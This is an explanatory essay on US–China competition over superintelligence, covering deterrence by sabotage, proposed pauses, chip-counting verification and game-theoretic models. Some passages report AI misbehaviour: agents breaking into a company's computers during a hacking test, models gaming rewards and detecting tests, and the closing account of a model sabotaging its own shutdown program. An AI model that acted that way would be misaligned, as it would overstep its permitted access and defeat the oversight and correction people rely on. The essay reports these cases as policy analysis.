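Many people who want the United States to race for superintelligence think it would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, one that not even a nuclear power could resist. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts this for the sake of argument and reasons that Chinese leaders who shared this belief would see an American project as a threat to their country's survival. They might attack data centers and chip factories before the project was finished, using cyberattacks,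 conventional weapons or a few small nuclear weapons in the hope of keeping the war limited.

Katzke and Futerman consider three conditions under which the United States could race without much risk of such an attack, and they think none of them would help. First, China might not realize what superintelligence could do, but then it would not be racing and the United States would have nobody to beat. Second, the United States might keep its project secret, but its use of electricity, chips and well-known researchers would reveal it, and even the wartime Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union. Third, China might hold back because it expected to win, but then the race would be so close that neither side could spare time for safety. Espionage is a further problem, because the American lead disappears if China can steal the results, and China has more reason to attack if it can't.

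Winning would also be dangerous. A country would need a very sudden leap in AI ability to gain a decisive advantage, because if progress were gradual, other countries would keep up or intervene. Developers would also find it hardest to control a system during such a leap. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge of a system stronger than foreign armies could defy Congress, the courts and their own country's army.

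Katzke and Futerman conclude that the situation is a Stag Hunt, which they call a trust dilemma, and not a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each country would prefer that neither built superintelligence, but would build it if it expected the other to. In one of their examples, the United States thinks its own project has a 10 percent chance of escaping control. It goes ahead because it thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers as bad as losing control of its own project. If an agreement cut that chance below 10 percent, the United States would stop.

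This argument is convincing against anyone who believes in a decisive advantage, but it doesn't apply to a government that only wants to stay somewhat ahead. It also assumes that leaders are well informed and take superintelligence seriously. Rendall and colleagues think many leaders will dismiss it as science fiction. They also find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless. In none of the six historical cases did one superpower attack the other to stop a weapon. But American leaders did risk nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and signs that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself might alarm a government just as much. Such a crisis could start over Taiwan, which China claims and which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

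### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and his co-authors think this temptation to attack could keep the peace. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), countries would not try to gain sole control of superintelligence because they would expect rivals to sabotage the attempt. The sabotage could escalate from secretly interfering with a model's training to physically destroying data centers. The idea borrows from the nuclear standoff, in which each side stays vulnerable to the other, and they compare it to the ABM Treaty. But unlike nuclear retaliation, which can follow an attack, sabotage has to work before the rival's project succeeds.

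Unlike a nuclear strike, progress toward superintelligence is not a single, obvious event. A country could keep adding chips and training slightly larger models without ever giving its rival a clear reason to act. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says the red lines are unclear and that nobody could monitor them anyway. Delaney collects replies to these objections in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. One is that vague threats can still deter, as when Russia has to guess what would make a NATO country shoot down one of its aircraft. Another is that a rival could start with small attacks that showed where its limits were and left time to negotiate.

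AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that watching a rival's progress is harder than the deterrence plan assumes. Satellites can photograph a data center but can't show what its chips are doing. A country might overestimate its rival and attack a harmless project, or underestimate it and act too late.

Critics also doubt that sabotage would stop a determined government, which could move its chips underground or spread a model's training over many sites. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* calls the basic threat not credible, because neither the United States nor China could carry it out without nuclear weapons. Delaney answers that AI chips are currently concentrated in a few places that are fairly easy to damage, and that protecting them would take a lot of time, effort and money, which might let China catch up. A saboteur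 might also hide flaws in a model, or claim to have done so, and leave its owner afraid to use it for anything important.

Delaney breaks the theory into three steps and estimates the odds of each. He gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gives a 60 percent chance that China would do enough damage to delay American AI by at least six months, and if it did, a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three is about 25 percent. This result depends heavily on the odds, which are his own judgments. If each step were 80 percent likely, the chance of all three would be 51 percent.

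In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that capable countries would probably threaten sabotage whether or not anyone recommended it, so the useful task is to make those threats less dangerous. Someone who accepts this might put data centers in remote places so that an attack would kill fewer people. Delaney notes that they might even leave the data centers less than fully secure so that rivals could see inside. But weak security would also make it easier for criminals to steal the models.

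*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends almost the opposite, that the United States make its AI industry more resilient by drawing on the measures that steadied the nuclear rivalry in the Cold War. Protected data centers would calm a rival if superintelligence would not be decisive, because, like hardened silos, they would give an enemy less to gain from attacking first. But if superintelligence would be decisive, protecting the data centers would be more like placing interceptors around cities, since their owner could race to build it without fear of interruption.

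### A system that nobody controls

Unlike the weapons in the historical cases, an advanced AI could pursue aims of its own. Developers train AI partly by rewarding results, and capable systems often find unintended ways to earn the reward. An AI can reach nearly any goal more easily if it has more resources and isn't switched off, so a superintelligence with the wrong goal would have reason to resist correction. Such a system would harm the country that built it as well as its rival.

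AI systems already break rules in this way. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Rendall and colleagues cite the incident as evidence that AI systems pursuing a reward knowingly break rules meant to constrain them. They add that the most advanced systems can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes adjust their behavior, so good test results may not show how a system will act in use. This is good evidence that developers cannot fully rely on rules and tests, but much weaker evidence that a future system could escape control for good.

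Experts are divided. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 40 percent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that AI would be seeking power by 2043. Fearon asks how anyone can usefully define something that people are assumed to be unable to imagine yet. Rendall and colleagues answer that a threat can be likely even if it is hard to imagine.

Racing would probably make the danger worse, because it leaves less time for safety research and encourages secrecy. Miles Brundage, who writes on AI policy, says in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that companies are already cutting corners on safety to keep up with each other. Hendrycks and his co-authors fear that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind.

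### How bad losing control would have to be

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) calculate when two self-interested countries would stop racing. In their model, which has not been peer reviewed, each country either races or pauses. Winning safely is worth 1, and losing to a rival that stays in control of its system is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the size of the winner's advantage. If a racing country wins, its system has a 15 percent chance of escaping control, in which case both countries lose *C*. A pausing country avoids that risk but moves more slowly.

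Take two equal rivals and let *W* be 1, so that the loser gets nothing. If both make the same choice, each has a 50 percent chance of winning. If only one races, its chance is

1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−1.5</sup>) = 0.82,

where 1.5 is the 0.15 of safety it gives up divided by 0.1, the model's measure of technological uncertainty. Suppose that losing control is three times as bad as winning is good, so *C* is 3. Racing against a pausing rival is then worth 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15 × 3), or 0.33, while a mutual pause is worth 0.50 to each.

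| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Pause** | 0.50 | −0.19 |
| **Race** | 0.33 | −0.03 |

Each country does best by copying the other, as in the Stag Hunt, and pausing is the better bet if the rival is at least 48 percent likely to pause. If *C* is below about 1.6, racing is better whatever the rival does, and if *C* is above about 8.9, pausing is always better. If *C* is 6, a country should pause even if it thinks the rival is only 13 percent likely to pause. This supports a claim in AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025) that countries can tolerate more doubt about a rival's compliance when a race would be worse.

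The country that is behind is harder to persuade to join a mutual pause. If the leader would win three times out of four when both countries made the same choice, the leader would join once *C* reached 0.3, but the follower would join only once *C* reached 2.9. The Soviet Union had a similar reason to refuse a ban on MIRVs while it was still catching up.

The results depend heavily on the 15 percent risk, which the paper bases on surveys of researchers. If the risk were 5 percent and racing gave the same boost in speed, a mutual pause between equal rivals would become stable only once *C* reached about 6.8. A pause in this model still ends with one country safely winning, so each side's 0.50 is an even chance of dominance. The model therefore shows when countries might agree to go slowly, but it offers little evidence about whether they would accept a ban under which nobody won.

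Roussel and colleagues think governments increasingly fear a loss of control, citing opinion polls and the AI safety institutes that several countries have founded since 2023. But the Trump administration has opposed regulation, arguing that it would help competitors. Two of the researchers are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence.

### The case for staying ahead

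The Soviet Union matched American MIRVs within about five years. A lead in AI might last much longer if AI speeds up the development of better AI. Rendall and colleagues think this speedup may already be starting, since AI coding agents are now crucial to AI engineering. But they call future progress highly uncertain, and cite researchers who doubt that AI will improve itself at an ever faster pace.

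If each advance in AI does speed up the next, the follower may never catch up. The race would then leave the leader much safer and the follower at the leader's mercy, unlike an arms race that both sides lose. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a lead would also help with safety, because the leader could give up part of it to spend longer on keeping its systems under control. Rendall and colleagues object that this would require China to do nothing while it fell behind, and an American government to choose safety over speed.

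But a decisive advantage may never come. Turning new ideas into weapons still takes manufacturing and military procurement, and spies may pass the ideas to rivals. AI would then spread gradually, as electricity did, and states that are behind could stay roughly equal to the leader in military strength. Katzke and Futerman accept that gradual progress would have this result. Gradual progress would remove both the strongest reason to race and the strongest reason to fear a race. In the Roussel model, the value of *C* at which a mutual pause becomes stable falls from 1.6 to 0.3 when the winner's advantage is halved.

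A government that doesn't know which forecast is right can still argue for building superintelligence. If superintelligence is decisive, the government wants to have it first, and if not, building it does little harm. This is probably the best strategic argument for staying ahead. But rivals would have the most reason to attack a superintelligence that was decisive, and it would also do the most damage if it escaped control.

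AI's civilian value is another serious argument against restraint. MIRVs offered no comparable benefits, whereas Rendall and colleagues quote a forecast that AI could bring a century of technological progress in a decade. In the simple game described earlier, two countries get 2 each if both build a weapon and 3 each if both hold back. If building also brings each country civilian benefits worth more than 1, both are better off when both build than when both hold back. Katzke and Futerman reply that a country can pursue a general lead in technology without racing to superintelligence. That works only if weaker systems can deliver most of the benefits and governments can tell projects to build them from projects to build superintelligence.

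AI may also help defenders more than attackers. It can find flaws in software so owners can fix them, and in some respects it might make nuclear forces harder to destroy. Biology could be an exception. Fearon thinks the main threat to great powers comes from AI that lets individuals and small groups make weapons of mass destruction. Meselson had a similar worry about cheap biological weapons. Such a danger gives rivals a common interest in limiting what AI can teach people, even if neither fears the other's AI.

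In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that a faster and more open race would be safer because it would shorten the most dangerous time, a long period before AGI in which each country has to guess how far the other has got. But racing countries have good reasons to hide their progress, so the race may become faster without becoming more open.

China may not be racing for superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues find that it does not obviously talk or act as if it were, at least in public. They cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who traces the story of such a race almost entirely to people and organizations associated with the United States. Alibaba's chief executive has announced a roadmap toward superintelligence with more than $53 billion in investment, but that is a company's plan, not a government's. The United States has also allowed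 Nvidia to sell some powerful chips to China, which would be odd if it thought it was in a race for survival. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may start racing if it becomes convinced that the United States already is.

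## Agreements to limit AI

As of early December 2026, the United States and China have agreed to talk about AI and, according to the United States, to keep people involved in major military decisions. Neither has agreed to slow AI development.

### What the two governments have agreed

In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people must make any decision to use nuclear weapons, according to *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* on the Czech site Centrum.cz. The two countries had held an official dialogue on AI that May, but *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) reports that they did not hold another for more than two years.

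President Donald Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start a "Super Intelligence Dialogue." The Trump administration calls AI in general "super intelligence," so the dialogue covers much more than systems far beyond human ability. After the two leaders' September summit, the White House said that the dialogue would next meet by November and that the two governments would open a channel for discussing AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it isn't clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 10 that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

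Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day Bessent told CNBC that both sides agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He also said in the interview that people should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, which would be a far broader promise. According to VOA, no written statement from the talks contains either version. The Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) says Xi asked that AI always remain under human control, but it does not mention military use.

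Even the narrower version is vague. Centrum.cz asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation at once or would have to confirm each strike. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Satellite images can't show whether a person or a computer gave an order. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington research institute, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. An officer who approved every recommendation would satisfy the rule while adding little judgment.

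Both governments give up little under the understanding, since neither wants a computer to start a war, and Bessent said that it had nothing to do with the competition over AI. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese organizations rent in foreign data centers. Trump said during the trip that the United States opposed "anything to control or stifle" AI. The two presidents promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. They expect to meet again in Miami in December.

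Some American companies have gone further than their government. On November 30 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said the company had postponed the main training of its next flagship model from November to January to strengthen its safeguards. Smaller-scale research continued. A few hours later OpenAI's leaders proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Amodei also called for federal legislation, because he thinks some companies will not comply voluntarily. Neither Anthropic's postponement nor OpenAI's proposal limits Chinese companies.

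### A pause, a pledge and a mixed strategy

The most ambitious proposal for the United States and China is Plan A, from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. *Agreements Have a Clock*, a working paper by the economist Li Gan (2026), describes the plan. The two countries would agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They would pause work on more capable systems in 2035, when AI had reached the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. Each country would declare its chips and data centers, and inspectors would count the chips and audit the sites. Developers could train models only in audited data centers and would have to make their research transparent.

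The pause would start late enough for both countries to get the civilian benefits of expert-level AI first, which partly answers the objection that restraint would mean giving up too much. But by then AI would already be powerful enough to speed up its own development, so cheating would be more tempting than it is now.

Another approach is to reassure rivals about how the United States would use powerful AI, without limiting its development. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use such AI to threaten their survival, even if it could do so easily. They want to prevent a rival from attacking out of fear before the United States has that capability. They respond to the objection that this would be a concession to adversaries by arguing that the United States would benefit too, because a war with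 a near equal would be extremely damaging even if it won.

Such a promise is hard to make believable. Governments usually back their promises by accepting a penalty for breaking them, such as a damaged reputation. Patell and Guest point out that a country with overwhelming power might not care about its reputation abroad, and that American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary. Leaders may also be replaced, or change their minds once they have the power. The United States could instead try to make the feared actions difficult or impossible for itself. Patell and Guest's options include writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how a model should behave, and designing hardware that keeps AI from having certain abilities. Some of their stronger options depend on technology that does not exist yet.

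The promise may not have to be fully convincing, because a rival would already be unsure about the danger. Suppose Chinese leaders think there is a 40 percent chance that AI can give a country a decisive advantage, a 50 percent chance that the United States would get it first, and a 50 percent chance that it would then use it to destroy their government. They would put the overall danger at 10 percent. If they would risk a war only to avoid a danger above 8 percent, a promise that lowered the last estimate to 35 percent would be enough, since the overall danger would fall to 7 percent. The numbers are invented, but the reasoning is sound for a rival that is undecided, though not for one already sure of American hostility. A pledge about how to use AI also does nothing to prevent developers from losing control of it.

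In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, the opposite of the sabotage threats behind Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. The United States would also gather as much intelligence as it could on Chinese AI and keep investing so that it did not fall decisively behind. Mazarr puts the most weight on making American society harder to harm, including through better cybersecurity, protected power and water systems, backup data centers and plans for operating after an attack.

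Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and at different times in different fields, so that no single moment gives one country control over the others. On that view, smaller failures of control and terrorists with AI-designed germs are more likely dangers than a sudden conquest, and resilience would help against both. If progress instead comes in a sudden leap, his strategy would leave both countries racing toward it. He argues that protected systems would still absorb some of the shock, but they might not help much against an AI that can find ways around their defenses.

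### How the proposals compare with the ABM Treaty

Plan A is the only one of these proposals that would limit development, as the ABM Treaty did for missile defenses.

| | ABM Treaty | A verified pause | An American pledge on use | Mazarr's mixed strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What it limits** | Interceptors, launchers and large radars | The training of more capable AI | What the United States does with powerful AI | Attacks on the other side's AI |
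| **How the other side checks** | Satellites and other national technical means | Declared chips, inspectors and audits | American laws, statements and technical barriers | Its own intelligence |
| **Standing commission** | Yes, though it could not compel anyone | Needed to keep definitions up to date | Not needed, though a forum for questions would help | The new dialogue could do some of this work |
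| **Withdrawal** | Six months' notice | Notice would have to match the speed of AI progress | Washington could change its mind without notice | Either side could drop its promise without notice |

Big data centers share some qualities that made large radars convenient to limit, since they need a great deal of electricity and take many months to build. But a radar's location and direction revealed a lot about its purpose, whereas a data center training a forbidden model may look exactly like one answering customers' questions.

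A commission would have more to do under an AI agreement than it did under the ABM Treaty. AI methods change every few months, so a definition of forbidden training could be out of date before a treaty took effect. The two governments can raise complaints through the incident channel and the dialogue, but they have not yet agreed on any limits.

The ABM Treaty let either country withdraw on six months' notice, which was safe because neither could build a nationwide defense that fast. In AI, six months may be long enough for a country to catch up with its rival, so a government that secretly resumed training on the day it gave notice of leaving an AI treaty could be ahead by the time the treaty ended.

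### Counting chips and data centers

Inspectors can count the chips and data centers that train and run AI systems, though they can't count AI directly. Only a few factories can make the most advanced chips, so their production records, together with trade records, would give an estimate of how many chips each country should have. Each country would then declare where its chips were, and inspectors would compare the declared total with the estimate and visit the sites.

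Checking the declared sites is the easier part. If a country had secretly moved 1 percent of its declared chips, inspectors who looked for a random sample of 500 would have a 99 percent chance (1 − 0.99<sup>500</sup>) of finding at least one missing.

Undeclared chips are harder to find. Suppose a country has 5 million advanced chips and the estimate from production records is accurate to within 2 percent. It could hide 100,000 chips without creating a clear discrepancy. With their servers and cooling, those chips might use about 140 megawatts, as much as a small city. A single site of that size would be hard to conceal, but ten sites of 14 megawatts each could pass for ordinary factories.

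Records of who has which chips are already unreliable. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, cite a 2025 case in which Singapore prosecutors charged three men with lying to suppliers about where servers with restricted chips were going. They also cite a Reuters review that found at least 11 Chinese organizations seeking to use restricted American chips through cloud services. A count by country would assign those chips to the country where the data center was, even though the customer was in China. These cases show how traders get around export controls that China opposes. A treaty would give inspectors access that American customs officials don't have, but only to the places China declared or agreed to open.

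Even a perfect count of the chips would not show what they were being used for. A company can use the same chips to serve customers, study safety or train a stronger model. Inspectors would need to examine records of the work and trust that nobody had falsified them. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), who work at an American national laboratory, contrast this with nuclear inspections in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. Under the INF Treaty, inspectors could tell the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25 by measuring the neutrons the warheads gave off. No comparable instrument can detect whether an AI system is dangerous. Researchers are trying to work out what happens inside these systems, but their methods don't yet give results that all experts would accept.

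Counting chips would also miss progress that requires few of them. If better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given result every year, a country can do four times as much with the same chips after two years. A spy can steal a trained model that took thousands of chips months to produce but fits on a few hard drives. Companies can also train a model on the answers of a better one, which researchers call distillation.

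ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind the United States, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American work so closely. It concludes that the United States could slow down on its own without losing its lead, because Chinese companies would have less to copy. This is plausible for a modest slowdown, but during a long pause China could finish copying existing American work and carry on with its own research.

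### Why a pause may become harder to keep

Gan tries to calculate how long an agreement like Plan A could last. In his model one country leads by six months. The follower makes progress through its own research and by learning from the leader, and what it can learn shrinks as the gap closes. A follower that secretly keeps working during a pause therefore needs more than six months to catch up. If *a* is the speed of its own research, *G* is the gap and *δ* is the share of the gap that it closes each month by learning from the leader, the time it needs is roughly

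ln(1 + *δG*/*a*) / *δ*.

If learning from the leader supplies about 80 percent of the follower's progress at first, *δG*/*a* is 3.9 and *δ* is 0.13, so catching up takes 12 months. In this example, less than 2 percent of the leader's compute could support the follower's own research. A 2 percent error in counting chips could therefore hide the entire secret program.

During the pause neither country's AI improves, but both keep adding chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months. A secret program that starts later has more chips, so it closes the same gap faster. A follower that starts cheating at the beginning of the pause needs 12 months to catch up, but one that starts in month 24 needs only 5.74. The longer the pause lasts, the less time the leader has to discover the cheating and restart its own work, although its lead looks the same.

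The second half of the model concerns whether both countries would pay for enough monitoring. Each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. If only one advances, it gets 3.2 and the other gets 0.6. If a cheater's chance of being caught in time is *q*, cheating is worth 3.2(1 − *q*) + 1.0*q*. This is no better than keeping the agreement, which gives 2.5, when *q* is at least 0.7/2.2, or about 32 percent.

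Let *m* be the average number of times a month that monitoring would uncover a secret program, and let *w* be the number of months the other side has to respond. The chance of discovery in time is 1 − *e*<sup>−*mw*</sup>, which reaches 32 percent when *mw* is 0.383. Each country loses 27*m* to monitoring, and neither will accept a loss greater than the 1.5 it gains from a pause. So *m* can't exceed 1.5/27, or 0.0556, and for a 32 percent chance of discovery in time, *w* must be at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months.

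| Month of the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring | Value of the pause after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 12.00 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| **12** | 8.61 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| **18** | 7.10 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| **24** | 5.74 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

The catch-up time falls below 6.89 months in month 18.9. After that, monitoring strict enough to deter cheating costs so much that both countries would rather race, which is worth 1.0. If monitoring cost half as much, cooperation would still be possible in month 31.8. The calculation stops there because the example pause lasts 36 months, so the leader would be due to restart before a cheater could catch up. If monitoring cost twice as much, the countries would never agree to pause. If the leader's restart were delayed by two months, the limit would fall in month 10.9 instead of month 18.9.

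These dates are not forecasts. They come from a working paper by a single author, who calls the payoffs and monitoring costs illustrative and used Anthropic's Claude to help with the algebra, code and editing. The model also leaves out false alarms and the risk that inspections could expose military secrets, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main obstacle to arms control.

An especially important assumption of Gan's is that the leader loses its position as soon as the follower passes it. But in his example, a leader that waited out the whole 36 months while the follower cheated would still be the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If building such AI first is what counts, the follower gains little from cheating and the agreement could last longer. His assumption is reasonable if a country could use even a brief lead to attack.

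The general point is more convincing than the dates. In the simple game described at the start, the longest acceptable detection lag stayed the same. Here it shrinks while the treaty is in force, so inspections that were fast enough in the first year may be too slow by the third. In the model, the agreement would not weaken this way if both countries also stopped adding compute. The ABM Treaty's limits on radars served a similar purpose. But a freeze on chips would also hold back civilian uses of AI, which Plan A is meant to protect.

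Gan suggests ways to gain time with smaller drawbacks. If both countries did the same safety research during the pause and let each other verify it, cooperation would be safer and therefore worth more, and it could last until month 25.5. Better protection against theft and copying would also help. Halving the rate at which the follower learns from the leader would lengthen its initial catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, a larger increase than it would gain from halving the growth of its research capacity.

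An agreement between close equals would be harder to keep. A follower six months behind but with as much compute as the leader would need only 4.4 months to catch up, which is below the 6.89-month threshold even on the first day. The two countries could still agree at the start if monitoring cost half as much. If China closes the gap in chips before 2035, Plan A would therefore need much cheaper or better inspections than it would against a weaker rival.

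The model also partly supports a pause by the leader alone. Gan starts from a pessimistic scenario by the AI Futures Project, in which an unrestrained race carries an 80 percent risk of catastrophe. A 12-month pause by the leader, with continued safety research, lowers this to 29 percent, and a 12-month pause by both lowers it to 27 percent. The main advantage of an agreement is that the pause can last longer without the leader losing its lead, and a 24-month pause by both lowers the risk to 7 percent.

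But that figure holds only if the first country to finish can end the danger from the other's AI. If it can't, the risk after a 24-month joint pause is still 79 percent. A country that slows down alone can also raise the risk. In one simulation, an American-style leader slowed down to keep its own monthly risk below a ceiling. This raised the global risk from 80 to 97 percent, because the leader spent more time near the most dangerous level while the follower caught up.

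### The objections of Dodge and Hochberg

Michaela Dodge, the critic of arms control whose history of treaties supports Colin Gray's pessimism, wrote her article on AI with Michael Hochberg, a physicist who has founded semiconductor companies. They call it a category error to treat AI as a weapon that governments can count and cap. The same model can write a legal brief and then a fraudulent email, with no change that an inspector could see. Countries compete over computing time, engineers, electricity and trained models, and Dodge and Hochberg think inspections and ceilings can't work for any of these. They disclose in a footnote that Claude largely wrote the part of the article containing this argument, using ideas from a conversation with one of them.

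A treaty could not prohibit "military AI" the way the INF Treaty prohibited a class of missiles. A verified pause would avoid part of this problem because it would limit the training of more capable systems, whatever their purpose. Inspectors would not have to decide whether a model was for lawyers or for criminals. They would still have to find out whether a data center was training a new model or running an old one, which is a narrower question but still difficult to answer.

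Dodge and Hochberg also undercut their claim that nobody can control compute. They want the United States and its allies to deny China advanced chips, chipmaking tools and cloud access, which would require officials to know where the chips are. Anyone who thinks that is feasible has to explain why counting chips with China's consent would be harder. One possible answer is that export controls can slow China down even if some chips get through, while a pause could fail if even a small amount of compute went undetected. A pause could fail this way in Gan's example, because a secret program needs so little compute.

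Their other main objection is that China would cheat. They argue that American courts and officials would enforce a treaty at home while the Chinese Communist Party made sure China did not comply. Since China is behind in chips and leading models, it would benefit from slowing everyone else down while it tried to speed up. They cite China's record on trade agreements, German violations of the Treaty of Versailles, and Soviet violations during the Cold War.

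The Soviet Union could violate the ban on biological weapons without facing inspectors or a renewed American program. Under a verified pause, a cheater would face both inspections and a rival ready to restart. That is why a 32 percent chance of discovery is enough to deter cheating in Gan's model. This figure depends heavily on the value of an unanswered breakout. If that value were 5 instead of 3.2, the chance of discovery would have to be 63 percent.

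Monitoring can be enough to deter a government without being enough to stop it. At a 32 percent chance of discovery, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. Cutting that to 10 percent at the start of the pause would require monitoring about six times as intensive, at more than three times the highest price either country would pay. An American president would be right to reject the agreement in Gan's example if they agreed with Dodge and Hochberg that China intended to cheat whatever the odds of discovery.

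Another problem, even if China were honest, is that a pause would preserve the American lead, as a MIRV ban would have done in 1970. Gan assumes the two countries would get equal shares of control if they raced. If the leader could instead expect 60 percent, the follower would gain less from cooperating, and the agreement would hold only until month 2.9. China might therefore want something in return for accepting a pause, such as access to chips, which is the kind of concession Dodge and Hochberg most want to avoid.

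They propose that the United States act alone, deny chips to its adversaries and move as fast as possible. They cite estimates that the Western advantage in chips and chipmaking will have a half-life of five to ten years, and think good policy could extend it to ten. At that rate, much of the advantage could be gone by the time Plan A's pause began in 2035, leaving the United States with less to offer or withhold in negotiations.

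Their strategy also does little about a loss of control, although they take the danger seriously. Keeping chips from China would not make an American system easier to switch off. They cite a 2025 experiment by Palisade Research, an AI safety group, in which an OpenAI model sabotaged, in 79 of 100 runs, a program meant to shut it down. When the researchers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged the program in seven runs, though these tests were contrived.
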